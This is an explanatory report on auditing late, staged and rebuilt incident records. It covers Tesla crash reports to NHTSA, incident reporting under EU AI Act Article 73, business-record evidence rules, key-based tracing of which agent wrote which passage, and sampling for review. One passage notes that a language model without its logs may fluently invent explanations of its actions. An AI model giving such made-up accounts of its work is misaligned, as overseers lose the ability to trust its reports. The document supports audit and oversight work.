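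Records of the worst crashes may also take longest to arrive, or never arrive, because Tesla learns of many crashes from data that the car transmits, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised this problem with NHTSA in a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

A correction for late reports that ignores severity can badly misestimate the number of severe crashes even when its total is right. Suppose 60% of reports on minor crashes arrive within a month, but only 20% of those on severe crashes do. After a month, the company has received 36 reports of minor crashes and four of severe ones. Correcting each group separately gives estimates of 60 minor and 20 severe crashes. If the analyst applies the overall share of 50% to both groups, the total is still 80, but the estimate for severe crashes is eight rather than 20.

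No correction based on delays can account for reports that never arrive. If the company withholds a fifth of its reports, past months will look complete even though they contain only 80% of the crashes. The formula will again give 80 crashes when the true number is 100, and waiting longer won't help.

The regulator needs a second source to detect withheld reports. Suppose news stories and police files show 30 fatal crashes in which driver assistance was on, and 24 of them appear in the company's reports. The company has apparently reported about 80% of such crashes, so if it has reported 40 in total, the true number is about 50. This method works only if the two sources are independent. If the company files reports because it has read about crashes in the news, the 80% estimate is too high.

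The comparison also has to begin with the outside source. Electrek is matching Tesla's heavily redacted reports to fatal crashes in the news, which helps reveal what happened in those crashes. But someone who starts from the reports can't find a crash that Tesla never reported.

Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate even from a complete count of crashes, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, as the senators' letter points out. Crash counts must also use the same definitions to be comparable. Tesla's published safety figures count a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the software was on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before hitting a wall, the crash counts under NHTSA's order but not in Tesla's figures.

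### Reports that arrive in stages

A regulator can reduce the delay by accepting an incomplete report first. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system file an incomplete initial report of a serious incident and send a complete one later. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadline, which is usually 15 days, or 10 for a death.

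Suppose a patient dies on 1 March 2028 after a hospital's triage tool gives her a low priority. The provider learns of the death on 5 March, but the tool's log for that night is missing. The provider has to report by 15 March with or without the log. A useful initial report would name the missing log, explain where it should be and estimate when it will arrive. If the log turns up on 2 April, the provider can then complete the report. (The example is set in 2028 because Article 73 will presumably matter only once the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.)

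Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so an initial report could stay incomplete for months. The authority can address this by setting a deadline when it receives the initial report. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must also preserve the evidence. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

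NHTSA also investigates in stages. In January 2026, it gave Tesla more time for only some of its questions and kept the original deadline for the rest (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

Staged reports make counting harder. An analyst has to link each complete report to its initial version, or the same incident will appear twice. Some incidents will also drop out of the count. If the log shows that the triage tool gave the patient a high priority and a nurse overrode it, the death no longer counts against the tool. If one initial report in ten normally drops out this way, an estimate of 80 incidents becomes 72.

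### Records written or rebuilt afterwards

A late report can rest on data that a machine recorded at the time. Tesla gave "Internal Data Process Review" as its source for some of the late reports, which apparently means staff found the crashes in stored data. A speed reading from the moment of the crash is just as reliable if someone finds it a year later, but a driver's statement written that late is less reliable because memories fade and the driver now knows what is at stake.

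US courts make a similar distinction. Under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, courts can admit a routine business record without testimony from its author if someone with knowledge made it at or near the time of the event. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a statement that a train driver gave his employer two days after an accident at a crossing. Although the delay was short, the Court reasoned that the railway collected such statements mainly for lawsuits, not to run its trains.

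A rebuilt log should also be judged by when and why its source records were made. Suppose the retailer loses an hour of both the agent's log and the gateway's file. It could rebuild a list of refunds from bank statements, warehouse scans and emails to customers. All of these predate the loss, and nobody wrote them to defend the agent, so they are good evidence of who received how much. They won't show which refunds the software blocked, and the only evidence of approvals may be a supervisor's memory.

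The rebuilt list should therefore name a source for each field, not just for the list as a whole. It should also state who rebuilt it, when and how, so that someone else can repeat the work. If it conflicts with an entry made at the time, that entry should normally prevail, unless there is reason to think the software wrote it falsely. If the retailer rebuilds two lists from the same bank statement, their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

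An agent's later explanation of its actions is much weaker evidence than records made at the time. A language model that no longer has its records can still explain fluently why it issued a refund, for example, but it may have invented the explanation.

### Recovering who wrote what

Companies can prepare for lost logs by leaving traces in their agents' output. Nian and colleagues report experiments with one such method, implicit execution tracing. As each agent writes, software slightly shifts the agent's word probabilities in a pattern set by a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can later test which agent's pattern best fits each passage.

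The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents that worked together on a text. Some groups passed the text along a chain, some worked through a central agent, and some formed a tree.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) traced to the right agent | 81.8% to 86.7% |
| Overlap between the recovered passages and the true ones | 0.814 to 0.843 |
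| Similarity between the recovered and true order of handovers in the final text | 0.912 to 0.949 |
| Agents identified after the removal of all agent names | 21.5% to 24.5%, against 0% to 4.2% for other methods |

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. If an agent wrote words 1 to 100 and the method credits it with words 11 to 110, the two passages share 90 of their combined 110 words, so the overlap is 0.818.

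The result in the last row is much less impressive than the others. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored near zero, so the measure was probably stricter than picking the right agent, but the method in the last row still failed in more than three quarters of cases.

The method also has to be running before the log disappears, and it works on text but not on payments. It recovers the order of passages in the final text but not which agents communicated. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check whether an action complied with a policy or repair a record that someone has altered. In Zhao's example of the email with a lost approval log, the method might show which agent drafted the email, but the verdict would still be undecidable because the auditor would not know whether anyone approved it.

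### Sampling when there is too much to read

When months of records arrive together, reviewers may not be able to read them all. Software can run simple checks on every entry, such as whether a refund was within the limit, but a person has to judge questions such as whether the customer deserved the refund.

A random sample gives a quick estimate. Reading all 8,313 of Tesla's records would take 28 days, but reading a random 300 would take one day. If six of the 300 described a traffic violation, the estimate for the whole set would be 2%, or about 166 records, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 360. The agency could use this estimate to decide how urgently to read the rest, which it would still need to do because it wanted details of every violation.

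The reviewer, or someone else outside the company, should choose the sample. If the company chooses, it can leave out the worst records, and even an honest company may pick those that are easiest to find. Late records also need a separate sample because they may differ from punctual ones, and a sample of all records may include too few late ones to show the difference.

It often makes sense to read a larger share of the records that matter most. Suppose the retailer has 2,800 refunds to review and time for 300. It reads all 100 refunds above €80 and finds five errors, then reads a random 200 of the 2,700 smaller ones and finds two. Each small refund in the sample represents 13.5, so the estimate is about 27 errors among the small refunds and 32 in total, or 1.1% of all refunds. Dividing the seven errors found by the 300 refunds read would give 2.3%, twice as high, because large refunds make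 up a much greater share of those read than of the whole set.

Random samples often miss rare, serious faults. If three of the 2,800 refunds emptied a customer account, a random sample of 300 would miss all three about 71% of the time. To find faults like these, the retailer should have software search every record for known warning signs, such as several refunds to one bank account within a minute, and give the matches to a person. The search will miss faults nobody has thought of, so reviewers should also spend part of their time on records chosen at random.
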